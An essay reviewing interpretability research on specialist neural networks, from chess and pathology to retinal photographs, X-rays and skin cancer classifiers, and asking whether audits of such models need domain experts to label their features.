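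People who name the features of a chess network often give them familiar names. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) adapted the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. He trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of lines and interpreted features from hand-picked examples, linking one to protecting pieces and another to rook threats. He didn't test these labels on players. A simple classifier that used all the features to pick out positions from the better lines had a precision of only 0.58, so the features may contain little of what makes a plan good. Poupart suggests that people may need to stay involved in interpretation, especially where it takes expert knowledge.

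Human chess concepts may fit a network worst in the layers that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could recover human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". They may be right, but those layers could also hold the same concepts in a different form, as Othello-GPT did when it represented discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

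### New words for the model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving such concepts new words. They use the AlphaZero study as an example and share a co-author with it. Chess players developed terms like "fork" and "pin" by playing, watching and discussing games together, and their discussions would be much longer without these terms. People who want to understand AlphaZero will probably need a similar vocabulary.

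A new word can also discourage false assumptions. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Similarly, calling AlphaZero's concept "space" would encourage a grandmaster to apply their existing beliefs about space to it.

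Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe anything new, but they think the longer phrases would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for giving a concept a short name once people have it, but it doesn't explain how they would learn the concept.

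A more serious objection is that a new word explains nothing until someone can use it. If researchers called the concept behind the bishop move "zorp", a grandmaster would know no more about chess than before. Hewitt and colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They count a new word as a success only if it lets people communicate something useful, for example by getting a model to do what they want.

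Their follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), applied this test to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. The researchers added a new word to the model's vocabulary. They then adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the word, until the model answered in a single sentence when they used the word to describe the answer they wanted. They repeated this for six other concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words achieved 92% of the intended change in the model's behaviour.

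The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, and tested each reply by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The model's longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, producing 83% of the intended change on average. The best single-word synonyms produced 39%.

One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened the replies of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because most people would never guess that it means "brief". A person who hasn't seen its effect learns nothing from the word, so being able to control a model with a word isn't enough to show that people understand it.

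Most of these experiments also reversed the AlphaZero study by giving a model a word for something people already understood. The earlier paper includes a small attempt to learn a concept from a model, in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the replies that an older Gemma model rated highest and lowest among its own. When they asked for replies that were extremely good in this sense, the model rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for replies that were extremely not good. People still had to read the replies to find out what the model rated highly, and one reply of the highly rated kind was effusive.

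The grandmasters had the opposite experience to people who read "lack", because they could apply some of AlphaZero's ideas without having a word for them. A word would be useful for teaching an idea to someone else, and researchers could test whether it helps. A grandmaster who had studied a concept would name it and explain it to a second player, using two example positions. A third player of equal strength would get the same positions and AlphaZero's moves, but no name or explanation. If the second player solved more new puzzles, the explanation would have conveyed something that the examples alone did not. A fourth player could get the explanation without the name, to show how much the name contributed.

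## Findings in medicine, biology and law that specialists had overlooked

The grandmasters had good reason to take AlphaZero's odd moves seriously, because the program wins its games. A network that predicts a mutation or a patient's survival has no such record, so researchers have to check any pattern they find in it on new patients. They also have to find out whether specialists already knew about the pattern. In the two best-documented cases, some pathologists had already noticed the pattern.

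### Hobnail cells and a lung cancer mutation

Some lung cancers have a mutation in EGFR, a gene for a receptor that drives cell growth. Doctors test for it because drugs that block the receptor work for many of these patients. Pathologists can't read a gene's sequence from an ordinary stained slide, but neural networks can often predict this mutation from one. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a network developed with 8,461 slides. In a trial on new samples, it had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.89, meaning that a tumour with the mutation had an 89% chance of getting a higher score than a tumour without it. Guessing would give 50%.

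*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) looks for the visible patterns behind such predictions. Its method, PICASSO, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on slides of 32 types of cancer. A pathology model called Virchow2 represents each patch of tissue as 1,280 numbers, which the autoencoder converts into 40,960 features, keeping only the 30 strongest. The researchers then rank the features by their influence on another network's prediction. In a network that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, switching off the five most influential features changed the prediction from "tumour" to "normal" for more than 80% of the tumour images.

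Two board-certified pathologists labelled the features. They began with the patches that activated each feature most. For subtler features, they also looked at generated images in which the feature gets stronger step by step. To make such a series, the researchers take the features of a real patch, raise feature $j$ by an amount $\delta$, and leave the others alone. The decoder then produces

$$\hat{z}(\delta) = \hat{z} + \delta\, w_j,$$

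where $\hat{z}$ is its reconstruction of the patch's original numbers and $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. A second network, Emb2Img, draws tissue to match the new numbers. Its design follows Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to make a picture that fits a written description. Emb2Img takes Virchow2's numbers in place of the description.

The series can separate things that always appear together in the top patches. If raising feature 811 in the invented lung example added black grains but no large cells, "anthracotic macrophages" would probably be the wrong label. When Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues raised a feature labelled "lymphocyte", the pictures did fill with lymphocytes, a type of immune cell.

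But the pictures also depend on what Emb2Img has learned. If carbon nearly always appears inside macrophages in its training slides, Emb2Img may generate both, even for a feature that tracks only the carbon. A large $\delta$ can also produce numbers that no real tissue would. The series is a good source of hypotheses about a feature, but a label based on it still needs testing on real patches.

The two features with the most influence on the EGFR classifier both showed hobnail cells, which bulge into the opening of a gland. Across 530 patients, the features' activity correlated with the EGFR mutation at 0.19 and 0.33. If 15% of the tumours had the mutation and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.33 would mean that a tumour with the mutation outscored one without it about 76% of the time. So the stronger feature probably carries a good deal of information about the mutation,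 but less than the best classifiers use.

Pathologists had recognised hobnailing as a sign of EGFR mutations at least 17 years before Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues called it a "previously unrecognized biomarker". Ninomiya and colleagues named the hobnail cell type in the title of their 2009 *Lung Cancer* paper on EGFR mutations. The review *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* (2010) listed hobnail cells among the good predictors of the mutation. *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation in lung adenocarcinoma* (2015) found the link again in a study of 72 tumours, 35 of which had the mutation.

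The PICASSO study had pathologists who could recognise hobnail cells, but it still presented a known link as new. Recognising a cell is a different skill from knowing what has been published about it. A specialist in lung tumours would have been more likely to know about the link.

The technical term was still valuable, because anyone who searches a medical database for "hobnail" and "EGFR" can find the older papers. A lay label such as "bumpy gland edges" might pick out nearly the same patches but wouldn't lead to that literature. Expert labels have this advantage only if someone does the search, and detection scores don't measure it.

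Pathologists had already found the link by eye in other patients, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence in these 530. Part of the finding may be new. The feature with the stronger correlation showed tapered, pointed cells, and when the researchers increased this feature, the cells became longer, darker and more abnormal. One figure labels it "Tumor with elongated nuclei", without mentioning hobnailing. The 2015 study had linked the mutation to tumours that look fairly close to normal tissue, so a link with a more abnormal form would refine that result.

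Lung pathologists could test this by scoring the rounded and pointed forms separately on slides from another hospital, without knowing which tumours have the mutation. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues agree that their finding needs validation in other patients. They compared the features with gene activity at 7,505 spots of lung tumour tissue, and the first feature had a correlation of 0.29 with the activity of EGFR itself. But all the spots came from two patients, so the result may not apply to other people's tumours.

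### Tumour cells next to fat

A neural network led researchers to a pattern in colon cancer that had no established name. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained the network to predict survival from slides of stage II and III tumours, guided only by the patients' outcomes. The factors that doctors normally record, such as the tumour's depth and whether it has reached the lymph nodes, explained just 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores.

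To explain more of the variation in the risk scores, the researchers used a second network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort patches of tissue into 200 clusters. They then calculated how much of each patient's tissue belonged to each cluster. Together, the clusters explained 73% of this variation in one group of test patients and 80% in another. Three pathologists described the ten clusters that contributed most.

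The highest-risk cluster, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature, showed small groups of fairly abnormal tumour cells among fat cells. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next riskiest cluster and 1.03 for patches in which tumour had entered small vessels, a danger sign pathologists already knew.

The clusters came from the other network, so this "feature" isn't a direction in the survival network's own activity. The analysis shows that the risk score rises with the amount of this tissue, but without an ablation we can't tell how much the survival network depends on it. Even so, the amount of tumour next to fat predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two groups of patients, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the network.

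The cluster still predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours in the same depth category (T3). They checked this because a tumour often reaches fat by growing through the wall of the bowel, so the cluster might only have measured depth, which pathologists already record.

They also tested whether people could learn to recognise the feature, by asking five people which of 200 patches showed it. The three who weren't anatomic pathologists were right on 90%, 93% and 95.5% of the patches, while the two pathologists were right on 87% and 90.5%. Five people are too few to show that pathologists are worse at this, but the result suggests that people don't need training in pathology to recognise a feature once somebody has described it and shown them examples.

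A later review of these patches may explain the pathologists' lower scores. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), pathologists found that some patches in the cluster contained no tumour cells next to the fat, only inflammation or clumps of nerve cells that look like cancer. If the answer key followed the clusters, less experienced viewers who mistook the nerve cells for cancer would have scored higher on those patches than pathologists who correctly recognised them and answered "no".

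Recognising the feature in selected patches is easier than using it on whole tumours. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues had two pathologists study the published examples and then score every slide from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing how the patients had fared. The table gives hazard ratios adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each ratio compares the risk of dying at any given time with that of patients who had none of the feature.

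| Tumour next to fat | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One area | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only patients with the widespread form had a clearly higher risk. The main analysis, planned in advance, combined the "several areas" and "widespread" groups and gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 (1.07–2.25) for death from any cause. For death from the cancer, the hazard ratio was 1.86 (0.95–3.62), which chance could explain. This second estimate is very imprecise because only 36 patients had died of the cancer.

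The pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. They chose the same one of the four categories 72% of the time. L'Imperio and colleagues point out that this agreement compares well with agreement on older signs. For tumour in small vessels, earlier studies found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary stained slides.

### The pathologists who had seen it too

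While Google's researchers were studying their clusters, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had seen nearly the same thing under the microscope. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) report in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* that they noticed it during routine diagnosis. The body usually builds scar-like tissue around an invading tumour, but in some cancers they found tumour cells lying directly against fat cells, with none of this tissue in between.

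Martin and colleagues published five months after Wulczyn and colleagues and mention the similarity. But they probably didn't get the idea from the Google paper, because their hospital's review board had approved the study almost a year before that paper appeared. Specialists could therefore find the pattern without a network, although they had overlooked it for a long time.

They gave it a stricter definition than the machine-made cluster had, counting a tumour as positive if at least one gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, touched fat at the tumour's edge. Two pathologists applied this definition to 449 tumours from two groups of patients, with agreement (kappa) of 0.87 and 0.77. In a timed sample, the check took 21 seconds on average. In the first group, positive patients were 3.5 times as likely to die of colon cancer at any given time (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.1),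 after adjustment for other known risks. In the second group, contact with fat didn't independently predict overall survival or spread to other organs.

The two definitions partly overlap. Reitsam and colleagues checked 175 published patches from the cluster against the Augsburg definition, and 117 of them (67%) met it. All 25 of the most typical patches met it, and none of the 125 patches from outside the cluster did. In this sample, "tumour cells touching fat" is therefore too narrow a label for the cluster. Tanaka and Taylor's findings about specific names suggested the same kind of error, though the Augsburg pathologists hadn't been trying to describe a cluster.

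The narrower definition, which requires tumour cells to touch fat, may still be better for predicting survival. Reitsam and colleagues studied 138 cancers without such contact. In 45 of them, tumour cells lay close to fat but were separated from it by something else, and these patients' survival wasn't significantly shorter than that of the other 93. Their overall survival did tend to be shorter (p = 0.22), and the groups are small, so closeness might carry a small risk that the study couldn't detect. If only contact matters, though, the description that best fits the cluster isn't the best warning sign for a doctor.

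Later studies support the warning sign. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026), Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues combined seven groups with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01) for death from the cancer. For death from any cause, the ratio was 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68) in five groups with 4,545 patients. Results were similar across groups. However, all the studies were retrospective, and one of the four analysts had helped to develop the Augsburg definition. Nobody has yet shown that choosing treatment by this sign helps patients.

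Other evidence suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to Google's network. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), a study of more than 4,000 patients, found that tumours that deep learning had rated high-risk were more likely to touch fat. Krogue and colleagues had used a different network, trained to predict spread to the lymph nodes, to find a cluster of image patches showing fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. Reitsam and colleagues checked 35 patches from that cluster and only 11 met the Augsburg definition, so it may be a related pattern and not the same one.

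The 2026 analysis proposes replacing the name "SARIFA" with "tumour–adipocyte contact" because, unlike "SARIFA", it describes what people see. An adipocyte is a fat cell, so the new name is also close to what a careful lay person might have written.

### Sex in photographs of the eye

Eye doctors have photographed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for decades without learning to tell men's retinas from women's. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that could do this with an AUC of 0.97. Doctors know a patient's sex before they see the photograph, so they have never had a reason to guess it or received feedback on a guess. Without that feedback, Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill don't hold, however many photographs a doctor has seen.

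People can see some of the difference. Yamashita and colleagues built a simple statistical model from features that people can measure, such as the angles of the blood vessels, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. The network does much better, perhaps because it uses further features or measures the same ones more precisely.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which features a network uses to tell the sexes apart in photographs, and then to teach people those features. They used explanation tools to look for possible differences between the photographs of men and women, then tested these as hypotheses. Before they were taught the features, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at the task, and no better than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations,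 a very large effect.

The first result is one of the few direct comparisons between domain experts and other people on a pattern that a specialist model uses, and the experts had no advantage. This fits the prediction from chess that experts do better mainly on familiar patterns. We can infer little from it about features that doctors use every day, because Delavari and colleagues chose a task that doctors don't practise.

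The doctors' improvement is better evidence for the description they were taught than an expert's approval of a label would be. Every photograph has a known right answer, so the description could only have helped them classify new eyes if it matched a real difference between men's and women's retinas. But the improvement doesn't prove that the network relies on the features the doctors learned. The retinas may differ in several ways, and people could learn one while the network mainly uses another. Researchers could check by altering only the taught features in a photograph and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

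It would also help to know whether medical training makes such features easier to learn. Ophthalmologists know the anatomy and can find a particular vessel quickly, but signs of disease may distract them. If non-experts improved as much from the same lessons, a description in ordinary words would be enough to teach the feature.

Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to find out a patient's sex, so this result matters mainly as a demonstration. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* presents the approach as a way to find new signs of disease. Finding those signs will probably be harder, because a diagnosis can be less certain than a patient's recorded sex.

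### Race in X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays. Radiologists can't do this and couldn't explain how the networks did. Attempts to describe what the networks detect have mostly failed.

The researchers therefore worked by elimination. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diseases in the image predicted it with an AUC of 0.61, so neither could explain the result. The networks also kept much of their accuracy when the researchers filtered out the fine detail or the coarse structure, and no single region of the body was essential. The information seems to be spread across the whole image, which makes it hard to locate and name.

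In 2024, Lotter found that technical choices, such as the contrast range and how much of the body the image includes, affect a network's predictions of race from chest X-rays. Some of the information networks use to predict race may therefore come from how the image was taken and processed, rather than from the patient's body. If so, radiologists may have been the wrong experts to ask. A radiographer, who positions the patient and takes the image, or an engineer who knows how the machine processes it, would be more likely to think of these causes.

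A feature in an X-ray model that is most active for patients of one race could easily mislead a labeller. Suppose several of its top ten images happen to show an enlarged heart. A radiologist might label it "enlarged heart", which is plausible but misses the link to race. A lay person would probably find no pattern, and an honest "I don't know" would be a better answer than the radiologist's label. Comparing the feature's activity with the patients' records would reveal the link without anyone having to see it in the images.

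### Defendants' faces

Faces are different because nearly everyone has practised looking at them since infancy. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan relied on this familiarity in a 2024 study of North Carolina judges who decide whether defendants must wait for trial in jail. A network given only the defendant's mugshot accounted for up to half of the variation in the judges' decisions that was predictable from the data.

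To find out what the network was using, the researchers had an image generator gradually change a face until the predicted chance of jail was much higher or lower. They then asked people without legal training how the two versions differed. One common answer was that the defendant looked better groomed in the version with the lower chance of jail. The method resembles PICASSO's redrawn tissue, except that no specialist had to interpret the images.

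Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this answer by having other people rate real mugshots for grooming, and the ratings helped to predict the judges' decisions. The researchers then repeated the procedure to look for differences other than grooming, and people came up with a second description, "heavy-faced". Neither trait was just a proxy for race, other demographic facts or the facial traits that psychologists had already studied.

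The researchers also checked whether people who work in criminal justice already knew about the pattern, and concluded that they didn't, even tacitly. Practitioners see many defendants, but they can't easily learn the effect of grooming from individual cases, because defendants also differ in the charge, the criminal record and much else, and judges don't say when a tidy appearance made the difference.

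Practitioners could still help explain the result. An untidy appearance in a mugshot may reflect drunkenness, homelessness or a struggle during the arrest, and the judge may know about these from the file. A public defender would know which of them come up at a hearing, and whether the judge sees the mugshot or only the defendant in person. An experiment could separate the effect of appearance from that of the file by giving judges invented cases in which the files are identical and the photographs differ only in grooming.

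So lay people could name this pattern and outside raters could confirm it, but explaining why it exists may require knowledge of the courts.

### Gaps in what experts have written down

In biology, the expert's knowledge often comes from a database instead of a person. InterPLM (Simon and Zou, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Simon and Zou compared each resulting feature with Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists record the known parts of proteins, such as the places where other molecules bind. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

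Some features were also active on proteins for which the database had no matching entry. This could mean that the feature also responds to something else, or that the database is incomplete. In one of Simon and Zou's examples, a feature that tracks a short sequence called a Nudix box was active on a protein whose entry didn't mention one.

Biochemists know the Nudix box well, but specialists hadn't recorded it for this protein. Someone who knew the motif could have recognised it from the sequence. Filling such gaps is useful because there are far more proteins than experts can examine by hand. The gaps can also make automated comparisons with a database misleading, since this protein's incomplete entry would make an accurate Nudix feature look wrong.

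Other features formed consistent groups that matched nothing in the database, and Simon and Zou had a language model suggest descriptions for them. The database can't confirm these descriptions because it lacks the concepts. A structural biologist might recognise some of the concepts, and researchers could test others in the laboratory by changing the relevant part of the protein and measuring which functions it loses.

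Sometimes the finding is a new use for a well-known pattern. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a model that screens DNA fragments from blood for signs of Alzheimer's disease. They found that the model relied heavily on fragment length, which they presented as a new class of marker for the disease.

Cancer researchers had been using the length of DNA fragments for years, because DNA from tumours tends to break into shorter pieces. The possible discovery is therefore the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's disease. Similarly, the link between hobnail cells and EGFR would have been a discovery if nobody had reported it before. Anyone judging how new the Alzheimer's link is would need to know the research on both Alzheimer's and cancer.

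A laboratory technician might also object that fragment length could reflect how the blood was handled rather than the disease. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. If one clinic supplied most of the Alzheimer's samples and another supplied most of the healthy ones, differences in handling could make fragment length differ between the groups. Testing the marker on samples that a single laboratory had collected and processed in the same way, without knowing who was ill, would rule this out.

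## Whether an audit of a specialist model needs domain experts

An audit is an organised examination of a trained model, which people carry out to decide whether to use the model, change it or learn from it. Hospitals and regulators could insist that a domain expert take part whenever the model is a specialist. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. Specialist models learn concepts from their field.
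2. Recognising these concepts takes training in the field.
3. Experts' labels are therefore more faithful than generalists' labels.
4. The audit can't achieve its purpose without such labels.

### How well the premises hold up

Specialist models learn concepts from their field, but they learn other things too. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of CONCH, a pathology model. Only 74 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features were active on their slides of lymph nodes and prostate tissue. A pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in the lymph nodes and 86% of those in the prostate each captured a single pathology feature. Five of the 74 responded to artefacts such as blur.

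Only some of the concepts take training to recognise. People who weren't pathologists learned from a few examples to spot tumour cells next to fat, and anyone can see that a picture is out of focus. Telling one type of calcification from another is probably harder. An auditor can't know which features need an expert until somebody has looked at them, and a lay person may not realise there was more to see.

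No published study appears to have tested the third premise directly, and skill at recognising tissue doesn't guarantee a faithful label.

Whether an audit needs expert labels depends on its purpose. Even if all four premises were true, the expertise could come from a textbook, a database or a set of measurements instead of a person labeling features.

### Three reasons to audit a model

Many audits look for shortcuts. According to CLP Magazine, researchers found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers and on how the patient was positioned, both of which differed between datasets. A label only has to make someone suspicious, so "letters in the corner" would be enough. Patient positioning is harder to notice, and a radiographer might spot it sooner than a lay person or a lung specialist.

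Researchers can sometimes find out what a model depends on without naming any feature. Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, tested networks that detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They removed every patch of tissue that touched a tumour and ran the networks again. The best network had made no mistakes on the original test slides, but it still reported cancer in 27% of the slides from which they had removed the tumour, and in 41% of those that had contained large tumours.

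This experiment required no labels, but it depended on pathologists, who had outlined the tumours. It doesn't show whether the network is at fault. The network may have learned a real sign of cancer, since a tumour can change the tissue around it, or it may have learned something about how the laboratory handled those slides.

Someone who has to certify that a model reasons acceptably has to answer that question. Certification compares what the model uses with what it ought to use, and in medicine the standard comes from doctors. Experts are hardest to replace for this purpose, though they are needed mainly as judges. If a lay person's label correctly describes the tissue a network relies on, a pathologist can decide whether that tissue should count.

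An audit can also aim to discover something new about the field. Lay people can describe a new pattern, as they did with the defendants' mugshots, but they can't tell whether specialists already know about it. Even the pathologists who labelled PICASSO's hobnail features worked on a study that presented an old finding as new. Such an audit therefore needs someone who knows the literature on the particular disease, or at least a careful search of it.

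### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave clinicians a central role in their audit of how five skin cancer classifiers tell melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two classifiers came from phone apps, two were academic networks, and one was a smaller copy of a competition winner. The audit appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and the preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the method in detail.

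For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to alter photographs of skin. From one photograph, a generator made a version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. These altered images are called counterfactuals because they show how the photograph would have had to differ to get a different label. The researchers designed the training so that a generator would change only things that affect the classifier's label.

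Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which, or which classifier was involved. They first chose the one that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the researchers turned the descriptions into a list of ready-made terms, though the dermatologists could still add new ones. With 192 photographs and five classifiers, there were 960 pairs. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in about half an hour, each dermatologist spent about 24 hours comparing them.

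The most common difference for every classifier was darker pigment in the growth, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Three classifiers also responded to an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of lines that dermatologists look for under magnification. But the classifiers also used the surrounding skin. Brown spots nearby or a pink tint could push the answer either way, depending on the classifier.

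DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint directly by digitally shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs and running the classifiers again. With pinker photographs, one academic network answered "benign" more often and one of the apps answered "malignant" more often, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This is much better evidence than the descriptions alone, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. They couldn't do the same for most of the other differences, because they had no reliable way to add a pigment network, for example, without altering anything else in the photograph.

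The colour test also showed that how often people notice a difference is a poor guide to how much it affects a classifier. The dermatologists had noticed a pinker background most often with the competition classifier, in 42% of its pairs. But the colour shift had the strongest effect on the academic network DeepDerm, whose average output fell by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without dermatologists, the audit would probably still have found the pink tint, the brown spots, the hair and the darker growths, which all have everyday names. It would have missed the pigment networks, or described them too vaguely to be useful. It would also have had no basis for judging which findings made medical sense. The dermatologists could say that dark pigment is a reasonable sign, that one model used it backwards on magnified images, and that brown spots may indicate sun exposure but don't appear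 in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma.

Clinicians working alone would have missed more, because they needed the generators to see what changed a classifier's answer and someone who understood image processing to recognise that a uniform pink tint could come from a camera's colour balance. Knowledge of the training data also helped. Darker surrounding skin pushed all five classifiers towards "malignant", most noticeably the competition classifier, which was trained only on photographs of light skin. The images can't show whether the cause is skin tone or lighting, but the effect could harm patients with dark skin either way.

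DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to the classifiers. An interpretability researcher could look for these by subtracting one image in each pair from the other and checking for changes that neither dermatologist mentioned. Agreement with dermatologists isn't a substitute for this check. It isn't even a substitute for accuracy, since the app whose answers agreed best with the dermatologists' wasn't the most accurate classifier.

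### A panel with engineers and social scientists

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023; published in *EBioMedicine* in 2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used a mixed panel. They examined eight classifiers that worked on photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, or chest X-rays. Some did tasks that doctors can do from the same image, such as finding a cataract. Others did tasks that doctors don't learn to do from such images, such as detecting high blood sugar from a photograph of the eye.

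The researchers' generator, StylEx, can change one attribute of an image at a time. For each classifier, they selected the attributes that changed the prediction most often and showed them to the panel as pairs of images. A clinical specialist described what was changing. The whole panel, which included machine learning engineers and social scientists, then discussed why that attribute might help the classifier.

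One attribute in the classifier for low haemoglobin was eyeliner. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin and went with a higher predicted chance that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was partly detecting who wears make-up. A lay person would have seen the eyeliner at once, perhaps sooner than an ophthalmologist examining the eye for disease, but linking it to haemoglobin takes some medical knowledge.

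Explaining another case required knowing where the photographs came from, which expertise in eyes alone would not provide. The classifier for high blood sugar treated a pale ring around the cornea as a sign of lower blood sugar. Both the rings and high blood sugar become more common with age, so the panel had expected the opposite. But the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy, and the classifier may have learned this.

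The panel also looked at a classifier that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient is Black. One attribute was the height of the collarbones, which look higher in X-rays taken at a patient's bedside. The panel expected bedside X-rays to be more common among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, but higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. The panel then suggested that bedside X-rays in this dataset came disproportionately from White patients.

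That explanation may well be right, and the researchers could verify it by counting. But the panel would have had an explanation for the opposite result too. An expert's ability to explain a finding is weak evidence for the explanation unless the expert predicted the finding beforehand.

Lang and colleagues say that probably neither technical nor clinical experts alone would have found some of these associations. This is plausible for the eyeliner and the screening programme, but the study can't confirm it because they didn't have separate panels examine the same attributes. The panel also reached its conclusions through discussion, so they don't show what each profession would have said on its own.

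The panel's best controls came from the clinicians, who recognised widened retinal veins as a known effect of smoking and spokes in the lens as a known sign of cataract. This confirmed that the method could find real signs. They also suggested that paler eyelid edges, which raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar, might be a new sign, perhaps because diabetes is associated with disease of the oil glands there. This idea needs testing, especially since the classifier's AUC was only 0.70, well below the researchers' target of about 0.8. For some attributes, the experts could see that the image was changing but couldn't describe or explain how.

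### SCOPE and the textbook description

Both audits needed many hours of clinicians' time. In September 2026, Lazard and colleagues published SCOPE, a method in which a program writes the description instead. It starts with a list of 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell", taken from the captions of educational pathology videos. A model trained on images and text gives each term a direction in the same space as the tissue images. SCOPE then rebuilds the classifier's summary of a slide from an average of about 25 of these terms.

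The classifier is linear at this point, so its score for a class splits into one part per term:

$$\ell = \sum_k u_k\,(c_k^\top w) + \rho + b$$

Here $u_k$ is the amount of term $k$ in the slide, $c_k$ is the term's direction, $w$ is the vector of classifier weights, and $b$ is a constant. The remainder $\rho$ is what the terms don't capture. If a slide has 0.3 of "clear cytoplasm" and the dot product of that term's direction with the weights is 4, the term adds 1.2 to the score. SCOPE averages these contributions over many slides, and a language model turns the largest ones into a description of one to three sentences.

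To test SCOPE's descriptions, Lazard and colleagues chose seven tasks in which the visible differences are well known, such as telling two kinds of lung cancer apart. They gathered the known signs from the literature, and a pathologist edited these into reference descriptions for 11 classes. A language model then compared SCOPE's descriptions with the references. The average F1 score was 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. A score of 0.50 could mean, for example, that half of SCOPE's statements were correct and covered half of the reference.

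SCOPE picks terms by making them compete to rebuild the image. When the researchers instead scored each tile on its similarity to every term, a common approach, the average was only 0.11, no better than chance. Many unrelated terms are similar to any given image, and the competition removes most of these false matches.

The reference descriptions cover how the disease looks rather than what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognised kidney cancer by a tint from one hospital's scanner, a faithful description would mention the tint and score zero, while a description copied from a textbook would get full marks. The benchmark therefore measures faithfulness only insofar as the classifiers rely on textbook signs. They probably do to some extent, because Lazard and colleagues picked tasks in which these signs define the disease. Still, SCOPE is poorly suited to finding shortcuts, since the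 researchers filtered out terms that don't describe tissue.

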